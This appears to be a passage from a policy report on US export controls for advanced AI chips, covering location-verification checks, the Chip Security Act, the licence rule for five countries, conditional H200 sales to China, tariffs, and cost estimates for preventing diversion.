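The cost of such a system depends on what it includes. IAPS estimated that a software scheme would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. CSET wrote later and also considered physical inspections. It called the cost "feasible but non-trivial" without giving a figure. CSET's description is probably the better guide to a national system, because people have to investigate the processors that don't respond.

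CSET favours a central system of delay checks, with inspectors following up the leads, but warns that such systems have serious shortcomings that have received too little attention. A smuggled processor can stay disconnected from the landmark, which makes it indistinguishable from one in a sealed box or a broken server. With these checks, Nvidia would have learned very quickly which of Megaspeed's 136,000 processors were running at the declared sites, but someone would still have had to open the boxes to check for the rest.

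### The Chip Security Act

Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. The original text, reproduced in ETO AGORA's *Chip Security Act* (2025), gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on every covered chip before export. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version in March 2026, by a vote of 42 to 0 according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act* (2025).

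The committee's version is looser because the department could comply without requiring any delay checks. It would have a year to require a "chip security mechanism" that, as far as practicable, reliably shows whether someone has diverted a chip. The mechanism can be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure, and the options include periodic audits or inventories at the user's site.

In the post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), who claims no legal expertise, rightly objects that the audit option's "periodic" visits need not be random or unannounced, so a dishonest company could prepare for them. The dummy servers in the Super Micro allegations show how far such preparation can go. Rehman also thinks the deadlines are far too long, though the department could move faster than they require.

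The committee's wording also covers only chips that move to or within a foreign country, so a chip for an American buyer would not need a mechanism. Hao Global bought its processors inside the United States. Nvidia would probably find it simpler to put the same firmware on every processor, which would close this gap in practice, but the committee's text does not require it.

The bill's prospects improved sharply in late 2026. Since July, Senate leaders had planned to attach it to the annual defence bill, along with the AI Overwatch Act, which restricts chip sales to China, and the MATCH Act, which covers chipmaking equipment. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval the plan needed, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). The House text of the defence bill appeared on 8 December. AIAIAI.FYI's *House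 defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026) reports that the text includes all three measures.

Lawmakers had become more interested after reports that US officials suspected a former Megaspeed executive close to Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, of links to Chinese intelligence. China denies this. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reported that the House could vote within days of the text's release. The tracking requirement was not yet law, because both chambers still had to pass the bill and the president had to sign it.

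### What Nvidia has offered and opposed

Nvidia long declined to support the bill. In 2025, after Chinese authorities raised concerns about its processors, Nvidia stated publicly that the processors had no "kill switches" or hidden back doors and that adding any would be a mistake. The Semiconductor Industry Association, of which Nvidia is a member, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

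Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the bill, gives a different account of Nvidia's private view. He said the company's representatives told him in technical discussions that chip tracking was feasible, though they never put this in writing. Nvidia did not respond to questions about his account, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip-Tracking Mandates Are Feasible* (2026).

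Nvidia's products support Foster's technical point. In December 2025 the company announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their processors across several data centres. A year later it said that "neoclouds" (cloud providers that specialise in AI computing) outside the United States would have to use it. IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026) reports that the tool will verify the identity and location of Nvidia's products for BIS audits. Nvidia also announced that it was looking for a chief compliance officer from outside the company.

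This would cover a company like Megaspeed, but not a reseller such as Hao Global or a buyer that claims to be an ordinary business. The tool also leaves the chipmaker to check its own customers. CSET would prefer that a BIS-certified third party run the landmark and reporting servers, because a company that profits from a sale has little incentive to discover that the chips were diverted.

### Objections on privacy, security and lost sales

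A delay check shows the verifier which processor responded and how quickly. It does not reveal what data or model the processor is working on, as customers may fear. But a full set of responses would reveal how many processors a company owns and where it keeps them. The search limits that the Semiconductor Industry Association proposed for factory data would reduce this risk without removing it.

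Nvidia's main objection is that hackers could exploit any access to a processor built for the American government, and that a remote shutdown could disable hospitals or banks by mistake. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* replies that delay checks need neither a back door nor a kill switch, and that the Chip Security Act does not require one. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, adds that processors already send out data on temperature and power use, and that working prototypes of location checks exist on the H100.

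These replies are convincing against the claim that tracking requires remote control, but weaker on ordinary software flaws. Firmware that responds to unknown parties on the internet gives attackers another target to probe. Some secure data centres have no outside connection, but the committee's version of the bill would allow physical audits there instead.

The commercial objection is that foreign customers will buy elsewhere. In *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), Todd Tiahrt, a former Republican congressman, urged lawmakers to leave the chip measures out of the defence bill for the sake of the American industry. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* asks whether built-in controls would preserve or erode global trust in American technology. China's questions about Nvidia's processors suggest the worry is real, at least for sales there.

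Supporters of tracking answer that broad export bans also reduce sales. rebuilding.tech's *Conditional export controls on AI chips* argues that a ban has to cover every country smugglers might use, which hurts honest buyers there and pushes them towards non-US suppliers. If BIS could see that chips sold to Malaysia had stayed there, it could allow more sales. This is a good argument for replacing wide licence requirements with tracking, but so far Washington has combined the two. BIS added Malaysia and four other countries to its licensing list in November 2026, and a few weeks later Congress took up mandatory tracking without promising to shorten the list.

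## Can a country restrict chip flows without holding back its own manufacturers?

American foundries have often sent finished wafers to Asia for packaging. Suppose a foundry in Arizona makes dies for an American designer, a packager in Malaysia turns them into processors, and the processors come back to a data centre in Texas. The foundry's customer and the final user are both American, but export law applies because the dies leave the country. If BIS required a licence and took two months to decide, the foundry, the designer and the data centre would all have to wait.

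A packaging plant beside the foundry would remove the problem, because a shipment within Arizona is not an export. Nvidia is extending its supply chain into the United States, but most of it is still in Asia. If the United States builds foundries faster than packaging plants, more of its wafers will have to go abroad for packaging, and its export controls will affect more of its own production.

### What a delay costs

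The cost of money tied up in stock is the easiest part to estimate. Suppose a $30,000 processor waits 60 days for a licence, and its owner pays 8 per cent a year for capital:

cost of waiting = $30,000 × 0.08 × 60 ÷ 365 ≈ $395

That is about 40 times the $10 per package that tracking might cost. The estimate is too high for bare dies, which are worth less than finished processors, but too low for a product losing value as its successor approaches. If that product's price falls by 30 per cent a year, the same 60 days cost the seller about $1,480 more.

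A company can avoid most of this cost if it receives a single licence for a year's output before production starts. Foundries often cannot apply that early because they may not know who will buy the finished servers. For them, when they apply can matter more than how long the review takes.

The best evidence that controls can interrupt production is still Nvidia's 2022 warning that a new licence requirement might delay the H100. Within days, the government gave Nvidia the permissions it needed. This shows that officials can fix such a problem quickly for a large company, though a small designer would probably not get the same attention.

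Manufacturers also warn that foreign customers will turn to suppliers outside US control. Few such suppliers of advanced AI chips exist outside China, because US jurisdiction covers nearly every production line elsewhere. Customers can more easily move work between countries. A designer that uses a packager in Penang could switch to one in Taiwan, South Korea or Japan, where BIS does not require a licence for most recipients. Malaysia would lose business, but the designer would still be buying from companies under US jurisdiction. The bigger danger for American suppliers is that governments which expect more restrictions will gradually make room for Chinese competitors.

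### What a diverted chip is worth to China

Epoch AI's estimates imply that China has AI computing power equal to roughly 2 million H100s, so 10,000 diverted H100s would add about 0.5 per cent. They could matter far more to a single company, since a Chinese laboratory with 20,000 processors would then have 50 per cent more.

In its November 2026 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security lists ways it fears a Chinese company or agency could use this computing power, including designing more effective weapons, coordinating cyber-espionage, stealing algorithms and spreading disinformation. These are reasons to restrict large amounts of computing power, but they do not show how much another thousand processors would matter. That depends on how many China can make or buy legally. If it has plenty, a smuggled processor adds little, and the case for delaying lawful trade to stop smuggling is weaker.

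Congressional supporters of strict controls do not usually weigh the matter this way. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, welcomed the November rule in the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), saying that the best American AI chips are "simply not for sale to our foremost enemy". His aim is clear, but he does not say in that statement how much delay at a packaging plant would be acceptable to achieve it.

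### The licence requirement for five countries

Since 19 November 2026, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within those countries. The requirement also covers related software and technology, according to Morrison Foerster. It does not apply if the recipient or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States and the company making the shipment reports it to BIS.

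The BIS press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), attributes the rule to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council rather than to BIS itself. AsiaOne's *US chip export control* (2026) notes that the rule appeared a few days after Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive, as doubts grew about whether the Commerce Department was doing enough to keep chips from China.

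The rule's explanation calls the risk of diversion in the five countries "higher-than-normal" in one place and "unacceptable" in another. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) objects that the explanation gives no country-by-country evidence and does not show how much more licensing would achieve than better enforcement of the existing rules. Bureaucracy Times is a minor outlet, but the objection is fair. The Megaspeed investigation and the Singapore fraud case provide some grounds for listing Singapore and Malaysia, and the buyer in the Super Micro indictment was somewhere in Southeast Asia, but none of these cases concerns Brazil.

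A defender of the list could reply that if BIS listed only the countries where it had already found diversion, smugglers would open their next shell company in a neighbouring country. Under the rule, the Secretary of Commerce can respond to such moves by adding countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. BIS also threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions, new licence requirements and a lower status in the US export control system.

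This flexibility makes it harder for a manufacturer to choose a site. A packaging plant takes years to build and years to earn back its cost, while the list can change much faster. A company that leaves Malaysia to avoid the requirement cannot be sure that its new host country will stay off the list.

License Exception ACM exempts most factories from the licence requirement. The table shows what a shipper would need to send Nvidia H100s to different companies in Malaysia, assuming the finished goods are for lawful customers outside China.

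| Recipient in Malaysia | To package or test the chips | To use them in its own data centre |
|---|---|---|
| American-owned company | ACM, or the exemption with a report to BIS | The exemption with a report to BIS |
| Private Malaysian company | ACM | Licence |
| Private company with a Japanese or Taiwanese parent | ACM | Licence |
| Company that the Malaysian government controls | Licence | Licence |
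| Company with a Chinese parent | Licence | Licence |

The new requirement therefore falls mainly on data centres. Among factories, it affects state-controlled plants and those that handle chips from designers BIS has neither approved nor authorised. Chinese-owned plants already needed a licence. A private Malaysian packager that works for Nvidia or AMD can operate much as before, provided its customers keep the records that ACM requires. If BIS had ended ACM along with the rest of the AI Diffusion Rule, suppliers to every non-American packager in Malaysia would have needed licences.

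### Does a company's headquarters show the risk of diversion?

The exemption for American companies would make sense as a security measure if they were less likely than others to divert chips. The known cases partly support this idea. Megaspeed is a Singaporean company, and the buyer in the Super Micro indictment was a Southeast Asian firm, so neither would have qualified unless it had an American parent. But Hao Global, whose owner pleaded guilty to smuggling H100s and H200s, is a Texas company. If it had opened a warehouse in Malaysia, a supplier could apparently have shipped processors there without a licence, as long as it reported them. And the people accused in the Super Micro case include a co-founder of an American server maker.

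A smuggler could also set up an American company. A Chinese parent company would disqualify it, but a Chinese individual who owned the shares directly might not, because the test concerns where companies are headquartered.

A better argument for the exemption is that the government can probably investigate and punish a violation by a company headquartered in the United States, even if a US headquarters is weak evidence that the company will comply. An American parent has managers, assets and records within reach of an American court, whereas a Malaysian or Singaporean company may have none. Applied Materials had routed its equipment through South Korea, but BIS could still read its internal documents and obtain a penalty of $252 million.

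Other companies can offer similar assurances, and BIS accepts them elsewhere in its rules. Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024) explains that License Exception HBM is open to shippers headquartered in the United States or in a Country Group A:5 country. A foundry may also rely on performance figures from an authorised designer in Taiwan. Under the November exemption, however, a Japanese cloud company needs a licence to install processors in Singapore that it could install in Tokyo without one, while an American competitor in Singapore needs only its supplier's report. Installing processors in Singapore rather than Tokyo may justify some extra caution, but that reason applies equally to both companies.

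Under the new restriction on remote computing, either operator needs a licence to rent out more than 12 million TPP to Chinese customers. This covers one of the main risks at a data centre regardless of who owns it, so the five-country requirement mainly adds protection against the physical removal of chips. It is hard to see why a Japanese operator would be much more likely than an American one to let somebody carry servers out of the building.

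BIS receives reports on shipments that use the exemption but no routine reports on shipments under ACM, so it may learn more about chips going to an American-owned packager in Penang than about those going to a Malaysian-owned one. If American companies are the safer recipients, BIS is collecting more information about the shipments it has less need to monitor.

On balance, the exemption reflects how easily the United States can enforce its law, but otherwise it mainly favours American companies. Extending it to allied companies that accept inspections would reduce security only slightly. It would also address the complaint that the US government uses the risk of smuggling to win data-centre business for American firms.

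### The responses of Malaysia and Singapore

Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, told parliament on 1 December 2026 that his government would accept American conditions on American companies but not on others. *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that, under the condition Anwar described, American companies may export the chips they produce in Malaysia only to the United States, subject to existing agreements. Malaysia would not agree to any condition that barred companies from China or elsewhere from investing in the country and making chips for their own markets. Anwar had put this position to President Trump at a recent meeting in Manila.

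BIS's summary of the November rule, which concerns what goes into Malaysia, does not include the condition. Anwar was speaking about continuing negotiations, so the final terms may differ. Taken literally, the condition would force an American company that packages processors in Penang for a German customer to send them to the United States first. That would let American officials see every processor before its final delivery, but it would add a journey and possibly an import duty, so the German customer might prefer processors from a plant in Taiwan.

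Anwar's reasons were commercial. Malaysia wants investment from companies such as Nvidia and Google, and Anwar mentioned a Google project worth $15 billion. His position also shows that American pressure has limits, because Malaysia can keep its American factories by accepting restrictions on them and still invite Chinese factories. US law would prevent a Chinese-owned plant from receiving controlled chips without a licence, but a plant that obtained its designs and equipment in China might escape US jurisdiction. A rule that drove Malaysia towards more of these plants would weaken American suppliers there and leave BIS with less to inspect.

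Singapore responded more cautiously. The day after the announcement, two ministries said in a joint statement that they were consulting affected companies and talking to American officials about how the rule would work. AsiaOne reports that these talks cover ways to provide "trusted access" for companies in Singapore. The ministries added that they did not condone companies using their association with Singapore to get round other countries' export controls.

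Trusted access was left undefined, but it might mean a list of vetted data-centre operators that could receive chips without a licence for each shipment. BIS already uses such lists for chip designers and packagers, and could apply similar conditions here, including full disclosure of ownership and inspections by American officials. Singapore's authorities could help, since local police went with BIS agents to a Megaspeed site in 2025. Unlike the headquarters exemption, this arrangement would treat a company according to what officials know about it. It would still exclude new companies until BIS had vetted them.

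### Selling H200s to China under conditions

In January 2026 BIS tried to reconcile the two aims in a different way, by allowing some sales to China if they did not leave American customers short. The rule, which BIS published in the Federal Register (2026), covers chips up to about the level of Nvidia's H200 that were already on sale in the United States. BIS now considers licence applications for these chips case by case if the exporter certifies, among other things, that

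- it can supply American customers without delaying any of their orders for advanced chips,
- the production will not take foundry capacity away from similar or better chips for American users,
- total shipments of the product to China and Macau will not exceed 50 per cent of the number shipped for use in the United States,
- the Chinese recipient screens its own customers and prevents unauthorised remote access, and
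- an independent laboratory in the United States has confirmed the chips' performance before export.

The 50 per cent limit is the easiest condition to check, because it depends on sales figures that the exporter already has. If American customers had bought 400,000 H200s, the exporter could send up to 200,000 to China. An H200 has the same TPP as an H100, so those 200,000 chips would equal nearly a third of Epoch AI's median estimate for all smuggling up to the end of 2025. A chip designed only for China would have no American sales, so its allowance would be zero. This removes the incentive to develop a China-only chip just below the performance limits.

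The percentage does not depend on how much computing power China already has. If H200 sales in the United States doubled, so would the number that could go to China. The limit keeps China's supply of this one product below that of the United States, but BIS's security concern is the total computing power available to Chinese companies.

The supply condition could be much stricter in practice. It covers existing and new American orders for any of the exporter's advanced chips, after allowing for normal delivery times. If Nvidia had unusual delays on its newest processors, it could certify that H200 sales to China were not adding to them only if it could show that the two products did not compete for wafers, memory or packaging.

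The condition on foundry capacity is harder to verify. A foundry with idle machines can make chips for China without delaying other orders, but if it is full, another order has to wait, and the exporter must be confident that the order was not for an American user. Only the foundry knows all its customers' orders, and it has good reason not to show them to Nvidia. BIS could ask the foundry, though even the foundry may not know where another designer's chips will end up.

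These conditions protect American buyers of chips but do little for American factories, because none of them requires any part of a chip's production to take place in the United States. Only the testing has to happen there, and the new policy applies only to exports from the United States, so a processor made and packaged in Taiwan must cross the Pacific twice to reach a customer in Shanghai. On the way it incurs the 25 per cent tariff, which is $7,500 on a $30,000 processor.

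The laboratory must be headquartered in the United States and have no financial interest in any party to the sale. It measures the processor's TPP, memory bandwidth, memory capacity and connection speed. The rule lets the laboratory choose a representative sample to test from each batch, but Nvidia's licence requires an inspection of every chip. Testing can stop an exporter from passing off a more powerful processor as an H200, but it doesn't show what happens after delivery.

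BIS relies on the buyer for that. The exporter's application has to describe the physical security at the Chinese site and how the operator will control access to its computing power. It must also list the remote users who are in China, Russia, Iran or five other places, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered there. A Chinese cloud company would have to list nearly all its customers, and the list would be out of date within days. A company that wants processors for its own research could meet this requirement, but it would be close to impossible for one that rents them to the public, which BIS may have intended.

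BIS's policy is also stricter for Chinese companies outside China than for those inside it. BIS reviews applications to export H200s to a company in Shenzhen case by case, but presumes it will refuse applications to export them to the same company's subsidiary in Singapore. It does not explain the difference. One possible reason is that sales to China under these conditions are open and limited in number, while a subsidiary abroad could obtain chips in several countries at once. Even so, chips in Singapore would be further from Chinese military users than chips in Shenzhen, and easier for American inspectors to visit.

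BIS expected the change to add about 100 licence applications a year and 28.3 hours of work in total, or 17 minutes per application. That is less than the 29.7 minutes it allows just for completing the form. Collecting evidence on American supply, foundry capacity and the buyer's customers would presumably take a company's lawyers weeks.

There is little evidence yet of how well the policy works, and the defence bill before Congress contains new restrictions on chip sales to China. If the sales go ahead on a large scale, they will test the claim that lawful supply reduces smuggling. A Chinese buyer who can legally buy an H200 with a warranty has less reason to pay a smuggler for one, but may still want the newer processors that the policy excludes.

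### Tariffs that reward domestic production

A tariff can encourage manufacturers to build at home without delaying their exports. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has said the government is looking to impose a broad tariff on semiconductors and exempt companies that commit to manufacturing in the United States, according to Law360's *Lutnick Says Semiconductor Tariffs Coming, With Carveouts*.

The details of the tariff would matter a great deal to the foundry in Arizona, because its dies go to Malaysia for packaging and come back as imported processors. If the tariff applied to the processors' full value, the company would pay duty on wafers it had made in the United States. At 25 per cent, the duty on a $30,000 processor would again be $7,500. An exemption for companies with American factories would prevent this, but it would also reduce the pressure to build packaging plants at home,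 unless companies also had to commit to packaging chips in the United States.

The tariff exemption and the export exemption would benefit different companies. A Taiwanese company that builds a foundry in Arizona could avoid the tariff but would still count as foreign if it wanted processors for a data centre in Singapore. An American cloud company with no factories gets the export exemption. If a government wants more domestic production, what a company builds is a better test for an exemption than where it has its headquarters.

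Tariffs do not directly prevent diversion, because they apply to imports. They could help over time if they moved packaging and server assembly to the United States, since fewer unfinished chips would then pass through foreign plants. But processors for foreign customers would still be exported once finished, and most known smuggling began after export. The government would also need a way to recover the duty from companies that did not build the factories they promised.

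### Four ways to control transfers between factories

A government that wants to protect manufacturing can regulate shipments between a foundry and the final sale in four broad ways. The costs in the table use the earlier estimates of $395 for a 60-day wait and $10 for tracking.

| Design | Cost to manufacturers | Speed | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual licences | Applications, and about $395 per processor if each shipment waits 60 days | Slow, unless one licence covers a long period | BIS can refuse a shipment before it leaves |
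| Exception with accounting, as in ACM | Perhaps $10 per processor, plus staff time | No wait | Records can reveal a loss afterwards, if somebody checks them |
| Exception limited to listed firms, as in the former VEU programme | An application, inspections and reports | Slow to join, then no wait | BIS vets each plant in advance and can visit it |
| No control on manufacturing transfers | None | No wait | None before the final sale, apart from general bans such as the Entity List |

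Whether licences are worth the delay depends on how many of the shipments would otherwise go astray:

cost per diversion prevented = cost of delay per processor ÷ (share diverted × share of diversions that licensing stops)

Suppose licensing stops half of all attempted diversions. The figures below for the share of processors diverted are invented, but they reflect the pattern in the known cases, where most diversion happened after the sale.

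| Type of shipment | Share diverted | Cost per diversion prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Between factories | 0.1 per cent | $395 ÷ (0.001 × 0.5) = $790,000 |
| To final customers in a high-risk country | 5 per cent | $395 ÷ (0.05 × 0.5) = $15,800 |

On these assumptions, licensing transfers between factories costs $790,000 for each H100 kept out of China, 50 times the $15,800 for licensing final deliveries. Many supporters of export controls would accept the lower cost, but few would accept the higher one when the same money could pay for inspectors. This supports the present arrangement, in which ACM covers the factories and licences cover many of the sales.

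However, an average diversion rate can hide a customer that diverts far more than the rest. The TSMC dies that ended up in Huawei's processors left lawful channels when the foundry shipped them to Sophgo. The share diverted from that customer's orders may have been close to 100 per cent, and a licence requirement for them would have been worth almost any expense. This case is also the main argument for keeping some control on manufacturing transfers. Dropping ACM's conditions would save a company perhaps $10 per processor, but BIS would lose its right to ask where the chips had gone between the foundry and the sale.

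Lists of approved firms handle customers of this kind better, because BIS examines each company before it receives anything. The lists are slow to set up, which is partly why BIS extended the interim status of authorised chip designers in 2026. They also favour established companies that have the resources for the paperwork. The benefit of being listed depends on the rules that refer to the list. In November, for example, South Korean packagers' attestations stopped counting for some designers. BIS can also remove a company at a few months' notice, as it did with the VEU plants in China.

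ACM already combines accounting with a list, since it covers 3A090.a chips only from approved or authorised designers. This seems the best available design for ordinary transfers. Restricting who can design the chips addresses the risk that a front company orders them, and the accounting addresses losses on the way. ACM would be better still if private and state-controlled packagers that accept inspections could qualify on the same terms, because a Malaysian state fund's ownership of a plant has no obvious connection with smuggling to China.

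The choice would change if factories were losing many more chips than the known cases suggest. If delays cost $395 per transfer and licensing stops half of all diversions, preventing a diversion would cost less than the $30,000 processor only if more than about 2.6 per cent of transfers were diverted. Losses on that scale should be visible in the ACM accounts, which BIS does not routinely collect.
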